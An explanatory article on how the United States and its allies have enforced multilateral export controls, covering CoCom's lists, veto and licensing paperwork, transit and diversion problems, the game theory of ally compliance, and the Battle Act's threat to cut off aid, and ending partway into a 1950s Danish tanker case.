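# How Export Controls Are Enforced Among Allies, from CoCom to AI Chips and Cloud Computing

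## What are multilateral export controls, and why must allies be held to them?

An export control is a law that forbids firms to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission, usually a licence. Export controls are multilateral when several supplier states agree to apply them together, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot order from another. The United States and its allies ran the best-known scheme of this kind from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Today the United States is trying to build a similar scheme to keep advanced computer chips and the machines that make them from China. In both periods, much of the difficulty has been with allies, who make up most of the other suppliers. They lose sales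 when they refuse to export, and they have often seen less reason to refuse than Washington has.

### The basic terms

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. The more axes it has (directions in which it can move or tilt the tool and the workpiece at once), the better it can cut complicated curves. *5-axis horizontal machining centre for turbine blade production* (Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology, 2002) describes a five-axis machine that the Japanese builder Okuma & Howa introduced in 2002 for milling turbine blades from solid metal. Bigger machines of the same family can cut submarine propellers, which also have curved blades. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter, which is why Soviet agents bought four nine-axis machines in 1981, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*.

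A dual-use item is a product or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, classifies milling and grinding machines with five or more axes as dual-use.

Suppose a Japanese firm wants to sell such a machine to an aircraft-engine factory abroad. The firm must apply for an export licence if the machine is on Japan's control list, which names the items that need one. The factory might later send the machine on to another country, which is a re-export. Diversion occurs if the machine ends up in a naval shipyard that the licence did not cover. An official makes an end-use check by visiting the factory to confirm that the machine is still there, cutting turbine blades. Japan might use conditional licensing, either by offering easier licences to buyers in countries with good controls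 of their own or by attaching duties to the licence. If the machine contains American parts, the United States might exercise extraterritorial control by claiming a say in the sale, although neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

A multilateral regime is a group of supplier states that agree on which exports to control, usually without a treaty. A partner state is a state outside the regime or alliance, such as a transit country, whose cooperation is necessary for the controls to work.

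### Why one refusal is not enough

If a supplier alone refuses to sell a machine that others can make, it loses the sale without keeping the buyer from getting one. This hardly mattered to the United States in the first years after the Second World War. Europe and Japan were still recovering and depended on American aid, so the allies' joint controls largely followed American wishes (Bown 2023). By the 1980s, Europe and Japan had leading technology manufacturers.

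Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* cites a consultant's estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including lost sales to other Western countries as well as to the East. Some foreign buyers had begun to reject American components altogether to avoid American re-export rules. In 1988 Congress amended the law so that the United States could keep a unilateral national-security control on an item only if foreign firms did not offer it, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

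If no single supplier can keep a good from a buyer, all of them have to refuse to sell it. Whether they will depends on what each gains and fears from a sale, which a small example with invented numbers can show precisely.

Two states can each make the machine, and a rival wants to buy it. If only one state sells, it earns 3. If both sell, they split the market and earn 1.5 each. If at least one state sells, the rival grows stronger and each state loses L in security. The results for one state are as follows.

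| | The other state refuses | The other state sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −L |
| Sell | 3 − L | 1.5 − L |

Suppose L is 2. If the other state refuses, selling brings 3 − 2 = 1 and refusing brings 0. If the other state sells, selling brings 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and refusing brings −2. Selling is better in either case, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both sell and end at −0.5, although each would get 0 if both refused.

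Now let L be 4. If the other state refuses to sell, selling brings 3 − 4 = −1 and refusing brings 0. If the other state sells, selling brings −2.5 and refusing brings −4. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Joint refusal holds as long as each side trusts the other to refuse, so a rumour of cheating can be enough to break it.

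The two cases call for different remedies. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argues that a multilateral organisation can work well where its members mainly need to coordinate, and much less well where each is tempted to take advantage of the others. Two worried states with L = 4 may need little more than a common list and reliable news of each other's exports, while two states with L = 2 need some reason not to sell.

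Members of real alliances tend to have different stakes. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the security contest with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade with China. We can represent this by setting L = 4 for the leading state and L = 2 for its ally. If nothing holds the ally to the controls, it sells whether or not the leader does. The leader's refusal would then achieve nothing, so it does better to sell too, leaving the leader with a payoff of −2.5 and the ally with −0.5.

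The ally gains 1 by breaking a joint refusal, so a penalty for selling or a reward for refusing must be worth more than 1 to make joint refusal stable. If the penalty or reward is between 1 and 1.5, the ally will still sell when it expects the leader to sell, but above 1.5 it refuses whatever the leader does. The leader gains 2.5 when both refuse rather than both sell, so it still comes out ahead after giving the ally a reward of 1.6.

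This assumes that the leader sees every sale. If it detects only one sale in four, the expected penalty is a quarter of the actual one, so the penalty must exceed 4 to deter the ally. Even taking the ally's whole revenue of 3 from the sale each time it is caught would not be enough, since a quarter of 3 is less than 1. If the leader detects half of all sales, the penalty only has to exceed 2.

If the leader punished an ally's sale by selling as well, it would hurt itself more than the ally. Suppliers face the same choice year after year, and Martin points to a standard result that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if the players value the future and can make credible threats to retaliate. In the example, the ally gains 1 from one secret sale and loses 0.5 in each later round of open competition, so the retaliation would have to last more than two rounds to outweigh the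 gain. But retaliating in kind means selling the machine to the rival, and the leader would lose 2.5 each round, five times what the ally loses. The leader therefore has good reason to look for a penalty that hurts the ally without arming the rival.

The tools of enforcement follow from this calculation. Agreed rules define which sales are forbidden. Monitoring makes those sales more likely to be detected, and it reassures states that would refuse to sell if they trusted the others to refuse too. Rewards and penalties change what a sale is worth, and they can come from outside the trade in question, as aid, easier licences or access to a market. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues more generally that governments need not treat the circumstances that obstruct cooperation as fixed. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, applies realist and neoliberal theories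 of international relations to export controls. Realists expect a dominant state to bribe or force the others to comply, while neoliberals expect institutions to keep states cooperating partly through side benefits such as freer trade among members.

### Help or punishment

The example leaves out that the firm earns the revenue from the machine while the state bears the loss in security. A government may sincerely want to refuse a sale and still fail to stop its own exporters. Scholars of treaties have long disputed how often agreements are broken through failures of this kind and how often by deliberate choice.

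Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally mean to keep the agreements they sign. They think neither this assumption nor its opposite can be proved by counting cases, so they defend theirs on practical grounds. Officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, ministries follow rules by routine, and governments are unlikely to spend years negotiating texts that they do not expect to bind anyone. They attribute most noncompliance to vague wording, weak administrative capacity and the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore expect clearer rules, technical help and openness to do more good than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

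Chayes and Chayes offer good evidence that states can fail to comply because they lack capacity. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without assistance. Chayes and Chayes also give an example from export controls. International inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two states that presumably had as much will and ability to control such exports as any.

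The word "presumably" matters because, from outside, a government that cannot see a sale looks much like one that has chosen not to look. Chayes and Chayes themselves report that, in the field closest to export controls, the United States used something harsher than assistance. In the 1970s, American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

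Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but deny that this makes punishment unimportant. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

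They then use a model to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from mutual cuts, but each would gain more by cheating. A state that catches the other cheating suspends the treaty for a set number of periods. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than about 37 percent. As in the two-supplier example, the punishment must take away at least as much as the cheating state gained, but it need not be fair or match the offence.

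The historical cases support the same conclusion, though less clearly. As trade rules became more demanding, governments made retaliation under the World Trade Organization close to automatic, whereas the older system had authorised it only once. Under the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced, and vague treaty wording does not explain the difference. Downs and colleagues concede, however, that several deep arms-reduction treaties around the end of the Cold War had little enforcement. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

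Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. The regime then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, which is the kind of transparency that Chayes and Chayes recommend. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule raised both the chance of detection and the penalty, so the case cannot show that transparency would have been enough without detention.

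In a later review of research on treaty violation, Simmons finds that the dispute between the schools has subsided, but that it is still hard to separate a treaty's effect from states' reasons for joining.

The enforcement view seems the better starting point for export controls. A ban on selling a machine when a buyer is ready to pay is a deep commitment by the measure of Downs and colleagues, and allies with less to fear from the buyer will be most tempted to break it. The management view matters more once a government has decided to comply, because penalties can't give it the precise list, trained customs officers and way to trace where a machine went that it then needs.

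### Timeline, 1949 to 2026

Wallerstein and Snyder trace the first four decades of these controls. Lipson covers the change from CoCom to its successor, and Lind and Mastanduno cover the American controls from 2018 to 2025.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | Congress passes the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up CoCom in Paris. |
| 1951 | The Battle Act threatens to end American aid to countries that do not cooperate in the embargo. |
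| 1969 | A new US export law gives weight to trade promotion as well as security. |
| 1979 | The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan. CoCom members then agree to propose no exceptions for Soviet buyers. |
| 1982 | Washington extends its controls on gas-pipeline equipment to foreign firms. Britain and France forbid their companies to comply. |
| 1987 | The sale of propeller-milling machines by Toshiba and Kongsberg becomes a public scandal. |
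| 1994 | CoCom ends on 31 March. |
| 1996 | Thirty-three states found the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser regime that leaves licensing decisions to each member. |
| 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act gives US export controls a permanent legal basis. |
| 2022 | The United States moves from controls on single Chinese firms to controls on China's chip industry as a whole, and seeks matching action from allies. |
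| 2025 | The second Trump administration adds eighty more Chinese firms to the list of buyers for whom exporters need a licence. |
| 2026 | Enforcement also concerns data centres in partner states and remote access, the use of computing power over a network without receiving the chips. |

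## How did CoCom set its rules and check that members kept them?

CoCom probably never had a written founding agreement. Its first members seem to have reached a gentlemen's agreement in November 1949 to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Members had no legal duty to carry out CoCom's decisions, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. Its delegates drew up lists of goods, ruled on requests for exceptions and exchanged information. Each government issued licences and prosecuted smugglers under its own law.

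The committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. By 1991 Spain and Australia had also joined, and the National Academies listed seventeen members. Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the same goods but stayed out because they were neutral. Both cooperated informally, though not always predictably.

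Several European governments doubted from the start that the embargo was legal, and because CoCom was informal and secret, they could avoid a public debate about it. As late as 1979, West German officials believed that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it. Little became known about violations, also because of the secrecy. When a member government broke the rules, American officials raised it in private and at a high diplomatic level, if they raised it at all.

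### Three lists and a veto

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list of dual-use items. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which they divided into three grades, Lists I, II and III. They embargoed List I items unless the whole committee approved an exception. They could sell List II items up to a set quantity. Members could sell List III items, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

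By the 1980s, members were using three criteria to decide what belonged on the industrial list, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. An item qualified if its main use was in making or operating arms, if it contained unique know-how that would directly help arms production, or if the target countries lacked it and were unlikely to catch up within a reasonable time. An item could come off the list if those countries caught up, so members had to keep reviewing the list.

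The lists were longest during the Korean War. By one estimate, they had 86 embargoed items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 and 170 in August 1954, after a major review. From 1965 to 1976 the number stayed between about 150 and 160. Some early choices made little strategic sense. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions a ban on typewriters.

Every member could veto additions to the control list and removals from it. A National Academies panel that studied CoCom in the 1980s defended the veto on additions, since all members had to agree that a new control was wise. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, the panel objected to the veto on removals. A single member could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and they might then claim to support it but enforce it laxly.

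A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country for civilian use applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests. They had eighteen days to decide, with extensions, and the decision again had to be unanimous. A government whose request was refused could still declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that governments had done this only about twelve times in thirty years. That figure makes compliance look better than it was, because governments often kept awkward cases out of the committee. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it approached other governments directly.

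Members turned the common lists into quite different national laws. The International Cooperation Administration's *Survey of East-West Trade in 1955* (1956), a report to Congress by the US foreign aid agency, describes them country by country. A French exporter convicted of fraud could lose the goods, be fined up to four times their value and go to prison. An Italian exporter who broke export control rules faced confiscation, up to three months in prison and a fine of up to 40,000 lire, or about $64 at the report's exchange rate. Italian courts could impose far larger fines only when the exporter had also lied to customs or broken currency law.

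### Why China had a stricter list

After China entered the Korean War in 1950, the United States banned all exports to it. The other members still allowed some exports, but they agreed to control more goods for China than for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom) to run the restrictions. Officials called the gap between the two sets of controls the China differential. It widened in August 1954, when members shortened the list for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe but not the China list.

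A trader could now legally sell goods to Poland that he could not sell to China, and Soviet bloc ships could then carry them on to China. Members had promised to refuse exports to Eastern Europe that seemed likely to end up in China. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (Staff Study No. 16, 1955), a confidential draft written for a U.S. government review of the embargo, found little sign that they did so. It described the known diversions to China, through both Eastern Europe and Western countries, as significant in quantity and value.

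Members no longer required an export licence for most of the goods they restricted only for China, unless the exporter was shipping them there directly. The certificates used to track more sensitive goods from country to country did not cover these goods either. An official in Hamburg or Rotterdam who saw them leaving for Poland had no document to ask for and usually no legal ground to stop them. The CFEP Drafting Group considered this the most serious problem in the enforcement programme. It doubted that anyone could fix it, because most members wanted looser controls on China and would resist new measures to protect the existing ones.

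Members dropped the differential in 1957 but later revived it. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, traces the later history through archives in several countries. In 1969 members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but refused to do the same for China, in order to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 and kept only computers. At the end of 1985 they reversed the differential in China's favour, letting each government approve sales to China of certain equipment in 27 categories without asking CoCom. West German officials had warned in 1979 that special treatment for China might break up CoCom, but the organisation survived the change.

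### How the paperwork followed a shipment

Suppose that in the spring of 1955 a British firm sells a List I machine tool to a factory in Cologne and ships it through Rotterdam. Nobody objects to the sale, because Britain and West Germany both belong to CoCom, but someone might send the machine to the Eastern bloc instead.

The German buyer first asks its own government for an import certificate, a document CoCom members introduced in early 1951. To get one, it promises not to re-export or divert the machine without permission. The certificate makes it harder for the British exporter to invent a German customer, because a German official has to confirm that the customer has made this promise. Illicit traders responded with forged certificates. Governments then began sending copies directly to one another, so an official in London could compare the exporter's certificate with one that no trader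 had handled.

The British firm then applies for an export licence and attaches the certificate. Licensing officials consider whether the exporter and the buyer are reliable and may order an end-use check if they have doubts. These steps are meant to catch front companies and buyers with no plausible need for the machine.

An exporter could get a licence for one machine and ship another. France had perhaps the most thorough checks against this fraud. Its officials could require a blueprint, photograph or sample with the licence application. Customs officers took random samples from exports at the port, and technicians compared them with what the exporter had submitted. Dutch customs officers could also check whether a shipment's route made sense for its stated destination.

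The machine then reaches Rotterdam, where a dishonest agent might redirect it to a Polish port. Agents had many chances to do this in transit ports. In the free port of Hamburg, for example, the local forwarding agent could choose the destination of goods that arrived on an ordinary bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo. Only the original shipper could redirect goods on a through bill of lading, which named the final destination. Before 1955, CoCom members had no common basis for stopping another member's embargoed goods in transit.

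From January 1955, embargoed goods from a member country needed a transit authorization certificate if they were heading for the Soviet bloc. The certificate showed that the exporting government had approved that destination. If Britain had licensed the sale of a machine to Cologne, for example, it would not have issued a certificate for Poland. If an agent then tried to send the machine to Poland through the Netherlands, Dutch officials could see that the certificate was missing and hold the machine. West German customs officers also detained goods without a certificate until the exporting country cleared them.

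When the machine arrives in Cologne, the German authorities issue a delivery verification, which certifies that the goods arrived and came under German export control. If London receives no verification, British officials know that the shipment may have disappeared on the way, and they can start asking questions while the evidence is still recent.

Once the machine is in Germany, its resale depends on the buyer's promise and on German licensing. The delivery verification proves only that the machine arrived, so the buyer could move it a year later and none of these papers would show it. Only a visit to the factory would reveal that the machine was gone. Galeev and Sastry say this inability to track goods after they left the maker was a frequent reason CoCom's controls failed.

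Changes made for convenience also weakened the import certificates. In CoCom's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959), American delegates reported accepting certificates that were valid for six months and covered unlimited quantities. These certificates still tied a named importer to a promise, but officials could no longer catch an excessive order by comparing the amount shipped with the amount certified. They had to rely on the delivery verifications that came back later.

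The system also needed cooperation from countries outside CoCom. By mid-1955 Austria, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Peru, Mexico and Chile had adopted import certificates and delivery verifications at least in part, the last two mainly for copper. A few countries outside CoCom had also agreed to join the transit scheme. Negotiations with others were slow, partly because the Netherlands and perhaps other members expected these countries to build nearly complete export control systems and to join the scheme publicly. Neutral countries found public commitment especially awkward.

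The basic procedure was still in US regulations as of August 2026, after both CoCom and the Soviet Union had ended. Under the *U.S. Import Certificate and Delivery Verification Procedure*, an American importer may have to give a foreign supplier a certificate that the US government has validated.

### Offshore deals, ships and suspect traders

Export licensing applies to goods that leave a country's territory. A London merchant could avoid it by buying embargoed metal in South America and selling it to Poland without bringing it through Britain. The United States, Britain and Canada banned such deals with transaction controls, which applied to their residents wherever the goods were. The British rule took effect on 7 January 1955. It also covered sales to a buyer in a neutral country if the merchant had reasonable cause to believe that the goods would go on to the bloc. Other members said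 that their controls on foreign currency would have the same effect.

Britain agreed to its rule as part of the negotiations that shortened the embargo list in August 1954. The Dutch had long said that they treated a Dutch firm's purchases abroad like exports from the Netherlands, and they refused to police transit cargo until Britain also controlled its merchants' offshore deals. Their position resembled the assurance game in the previous section, because they would accept a control only if a competitor accepted the equivalent. The matter was settled by a package that gave every government something, including a shorter list to enforce.

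Shipping controls mainly targeted trade with China and North Korea. Britain required its larger ships to have a licence to sail there and banned about a hundred kinds of cargo. Greece banned its ships from Chinese and North Korean ports, while Denmark relied on a voluntary agreement with its shipowners. The Norwegian government announced that Norway's war-risk insurers would not cover ships delivering strategic goods to those ports. Britain and the United States also denied fuel to any ship carrying embargoed cargo.

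These measures had limited effect, because ships from the Soviet bloc could carry the same goods. A Western ship could also unload at a Soviet port in the Far East, and the cargo might then continue to China. American officials wanted to extend voyage licensing to those ports, but Britain and others asked for conclusive evidence that goods were taking this route, which the Americans did not have.

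US agencies kept confidential watch lists of people and firms they suspected of illicit trade. Officials used them to screen licence applications and to tell embassies which buyers to check more closely. In Washington, a group called the Diversion Control Network tried to stop individual shipments before they reached the bloc. It brought together the State, Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments and the CIA, and decided which agency would act in each case. Economic defence officers at the main American posts abroad worked on the same cases, with a coordinator for Europe. The network depended heavily on intelligence because the goods might already have crossed the border by the time anyone discovered a false document.

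### What Staff Study No. 16 found

Staff Study No. 16 gives the clearest picture of how all this worked. It was written with access to diversion cases and intelligence, and because it was meant for colleagues, it could be frank about allies and about American mistakes. But it judged other governments by American standards, and asserted with some confidence that US laws were markedly more useful for the purpose than those of most other members.

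The drafters cited a separate study, which had concluded that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper reached the Soviet bloc from the rest of the world in 1951, despite CoCom's controls. Import certificates were new that year, and neither the transit scheme nor Britain's offshore controls existed. The drafters had no comparable figure for 1955, so they could not tell whether the later measures had reduced the leakage. They wrote that it was too early to judge the new controls, but several members were already interpreting the transit rules more narrowly than Washington had expected.

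In June 1951, CoCom created a procedure for discussing diversions. Delegates could coordinate to stop a shipment in transit or review a closed case to find the loophole. The United States hoped that its allies would complain to one another instead of leaving every complaint to the Americans. Four years later, members had brought relatively few cases. The drafters blamed apathy and reluctance among the allies, but they admitted that the United States had also held back some cases.

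Members never accepted a common watch list either. The only firms they agreed to identify jointly were communist-controlled companies in Austria. A trader caught by one government could therefore try again in another country, where the licensing officer might never have heard of him. Some governments were cautious because their laws restricted the collection of commercial intelligence, and an official who named a suspect risked a suit for libel or slander.

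Many allied enforcement agencies had too few staff, and some of their officers did not know what the controls were for. The control lists were also hard to apply, because whether a machine needed a licence could depend on a technical detail that an ordinary customs officer was not trained to recognise. The traders evading the controls were often professionals with years of experience in East-West trade, and in several countries the law gave officials too little power to investigate or punish them. American officials relied on administrative orders that suspended a trader's export privileges, because they could rarely collect evidence strong enough for a criminal court. By 1955 they had suspended well over 500 people and firms, American and foreign. Most allies used such sanctions much less.

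These findings bear on the previous section's dispute over whether states break agreements because they cannot comply or because they choose not to. Understaffed agencies and untrained customs officers are failures of capacity. But the drafters thought the most important cause might be the political climate in Europe, which made governments reluctant about the whole programme. They also noted that economic ministries preferred to promote trade, and that some countries would not tighten controls before their competitors did. A government that disliked the embargo had little reason to hire more inspectors, so a lack of commitment could have caused some of the failures of capacity.

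The United States had become what the drafters called an "international policeman". American officials investigated cases abroad, pressed other governments to act and sometimes paid for measures to stop a shipment, even when the goods were not American. Some foreign ministries politely told them that such cases were none of their business. Penalties on foreign firms caused more resentment, particularly if the firm had obeyed local law. In 1954, to encourage foreign governments to investigate first, Washington changed its programme for withholding privileges from such firms. The drafters had come to think that a private tip often achieved more than public exposure, which embarrassed the government whose help they needed.

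Some measures worked. The direct exchange of import certificates, with other improvements, appeared to have largely ended forgery. The exchange did not require customs officers to have engineering expertise or governments to share their suspicions of particular firms. The Diversion Control Network had at least made clear who in Washington was responsible for each case. Prior consultation in CoCom had discouraged members from promising embargoed goods in new trade agreements with the bloc. Technical teams from all but three CoCom countries had visited the United States, and American experts had gone to seven of the main trading members. The visits taught officials how their counterparts issued licences and inspected cargo, though the drafters wanted Europeans to start visiting one another as well.

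They recommended no great expansion of enforcement while the wider embargo policy was under review. Instead, they proposed pressing members to bring more cases to CoCom, creating a subcommittee where investigators from different countries could exchange information, and collecting better intelligence. The call for better intelligence was partly self-criticism, since they saw much room for better cooperation among American officials abroad.

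### Exceptions in the years of détente

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union sought better relations, and Western firms looked for customers in the East. Members kept the embargo list but allowed more and more sales of listed goods. The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the following figures for the later years.

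| Year | Requests | Of which from the United States | Refused | Value approved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 | 214 |

CoCom refused less than 1% of requests in 1974 and about 3% in 1977. Delegates may have become lenient, or governments may have rejected weak applications at home and submitted only promising ones to CoCom. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and they exclude any sale that a government never submitted.

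Although the United States was known as the strictest member, it asked for a surprising number of exceptions. American firms led the world in computers, which the embargo covered extensively, and computers made up 63 percent of the value of exceptions approved in 1977. But the United States also objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused that year. To other members, Washington seemed to be helping its own exporters while blocking theirs.

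American delays deepened the suspicion. When Congress's General Accounting Office examined 76 requests that other members had made in 1977, it found that the United States reserved its opinion more often than other members, and for longer. Some American officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines. Foreign firms wondered whether Washington was holding up their sales so that American competitors could catch up. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked sales of a product until they could make it themselves. The National Academies panel later looked for evidence that the United States had used the process for commercial advantage and found none. In Washington, several departments examined each request, which was probably enough to explain the delays.

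Members competed over exceptions. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let IBM sell a computer to a factory in the Chinese city of Shenyang. Japan objected that the main parts came from outside the United States and that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled them, so the request should come from Tokyo. West Germany, which had had similar disputes with IBM, took Japan's side. No one in the dispute argued that the sale was dangerous. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one, and CoCom approved it. Gong recounts that IBM did not ship the computer until March 1980.

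Some exceptions did have military consequences. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that they probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance. Other sales avoided the procedure. In 1972 a French supplier used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles. France also sold the Soviet Union milling machines and later described them as only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

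French and West German officials thought commercial rivalry helped enforce the rules, because firms watched for illegal sales by their competitors. This cost governments nothing and probably uncovered some cases. It would have worked best where a rival had lost an order and could guess who had won it. A firm that was breaking the rules itself had good reason not to report others, and a specialised supplier might have no rival to watch it.

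### What the reforms of the 1980s changed

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom members accepted an American policy of allowing no exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, which lasted until after Soviet troops withdrew in 1989. *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors for the National Academy of Sciences, classifies the policy as a response to the invasion, because members had not newly decided that every such sale was a military risk. The policy ended much of the case-by-case bargaining over sales to Moscow, but members could still request exceptions for Eastern Europe and China.

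President Reagan persuaded the allies to hold a ministerial meeting of CoCom in January 1982, the first in 25 years. They met again in April 1983 and February 1985. At the first meeting they called for national controls of "equal effectiveness" and for better ways to stop re-exports through countries outside CoCom. Later they discussed the shortage of staff, space and equipment in Paris, goods diverted in transit, and know-how that crossed borders without a physical shipment.

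CoCom members also changed how they wrote the rules. Before 1985 they reviewed the lists every three years. From then on they reviewed a quarter of the industrial list each year, and the changes took effect at the end of that year. After ten years of argument, they agreed on which computers to control and dropped the simpler models. They added controls on some machine tools, robots, chipmaking equipment and software. Defence ministries gained a larger role through a new group of military advisers. Smaller members had often relied on companies to judge technical questions, which raised the suspicion that those companies were learning about their competitors' sales.

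The industrial list now had more grades of control. The most sensitive exports to communist countries needed unanimous approval. For some less advanced items, CoCom promised favourable consideration if the sale met stated conditions, or a decision within 45 days that would cover the whole product type. For others, a government only had to notify CoCom 30 days before shipment. For the least sensitive items, a government could approve the sale itself and report it afterwards. This spared the committee many routine cases but made correct classification more important. Governments often disagreed about which grade a product belonged in, and CoCom kept no computerised file of past decisions.

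The National Academies panel judged that these reforms had made CoCom reasonably effective and much more reliable than a few years earlier. Enforcement had improved less than the lists. Some governments still gave enforcement too little money or attention, and their exporters were more likely than American firms to ship a doubtful item without asking for a licence.

The panel found several of the gaps that American officials had described in 1955. Few members checked customers in Western countries before or after a sale, and few had a formal list of traders barred from exporting. Members asked for import certificates and delivery verifications from only a handful of countries outside CoCom. The panel called the surveillance of exports to countries outside CoCom the weakest part of the system. Some of these countries had agreed to control the re-export of CoCom members' goods, but most refused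 to restrict similar goods they made themselves.

Officials in Europe and Asia told the panel that the list was longer than CoCom could enforce. The panel agreed that a shorter list would be more credible with customs officers and exporters. It would also make cooperation easier for newly industrialising countries, which were beginning to produce the simpler controlled goods and did not want to stop selling them.

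## Did threatening to cut off aid make allies comply?

CoCom could not punish a member that ignored its decisions, but the United States could, because most members depended on American aid. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of October 1951, usually called the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama, required the government to end aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the bill. No president ever used it to end a country's aid.

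### What the law required

*Public Law 213*, passed by Congress in 1951, opens with a general policy that the United States would give no military, economic or financial aid to a country that did not embargo arms and strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Averell Harriman, who directed the aid programme under President Truman, was also the Administrator responsible for listing the embargoed goods within thirty days. The list had to cover arms, ammunition, atomic energy materials, petroleum, strategic transport equipment and items "of primary strategic significance" for making arms. Harriman had to consult other American departments and keep aid recipients informed, but unlike in CoCom, he did not need the recipients' consent. The embargo took effect on 24 January 1952.

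Under the act, if a recipient "knowingly permits" the shipment of a listed item, all its aid shall end "forthwith" on the Administrator's recommendation. A government would therefore not lose its aid if a smuggler had deceived it. But the act provided no smaller penalty, so a government that approved the sale of a single grinding machine could lose all its aid. Aid could resume only after the President found that the country had taken adequate measures to ensure full compliance.

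The President could continue aid if "unusual circumstances" meant that ending it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". He had to weigh the country's contribution to Western security, the importance of the aid, the importance of the country's imports from the bloc, and the quality of its export controls. He could not make an exception for exports of arms, ammunition, implements of war or atomic energy materials. When he continued aid, he had to report his reasons at once to six congressional committees, and he had to review all such decisions every quarter.

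Title II of the act required the United States to negotiate controls on less sensitive goods, such as rubber, with each aid recipient. Aid would end if the President determined that a country was "not effectively cooperating" or was not supplying enough information for him to tell. Title II did not let him waive this test, but a waiver was hardly necessary because aid continued until he made that determination.

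The waiver had a weakness as a tool of deterrence because none of the four considerations covered what other allies would conclude if aid continued. By the time a case reached the President, the goods had already been shipped, and stopping aid could not bring them back. Cutting off aid might prevent future shipments, but that was its only benefit, and it would damage the alliance immediately.

### The Danish tanker

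Denmark agreed in 1948 to supply the Soviet Union with two tankers, and a Danish shipyard signed the contract in 1949. The Soviet Union provided materials for the ships, which cost about $3 million each. The deal was no secret, but Time reported that Washington did not protest officially until June 1952, when the first ship was nearly ready.

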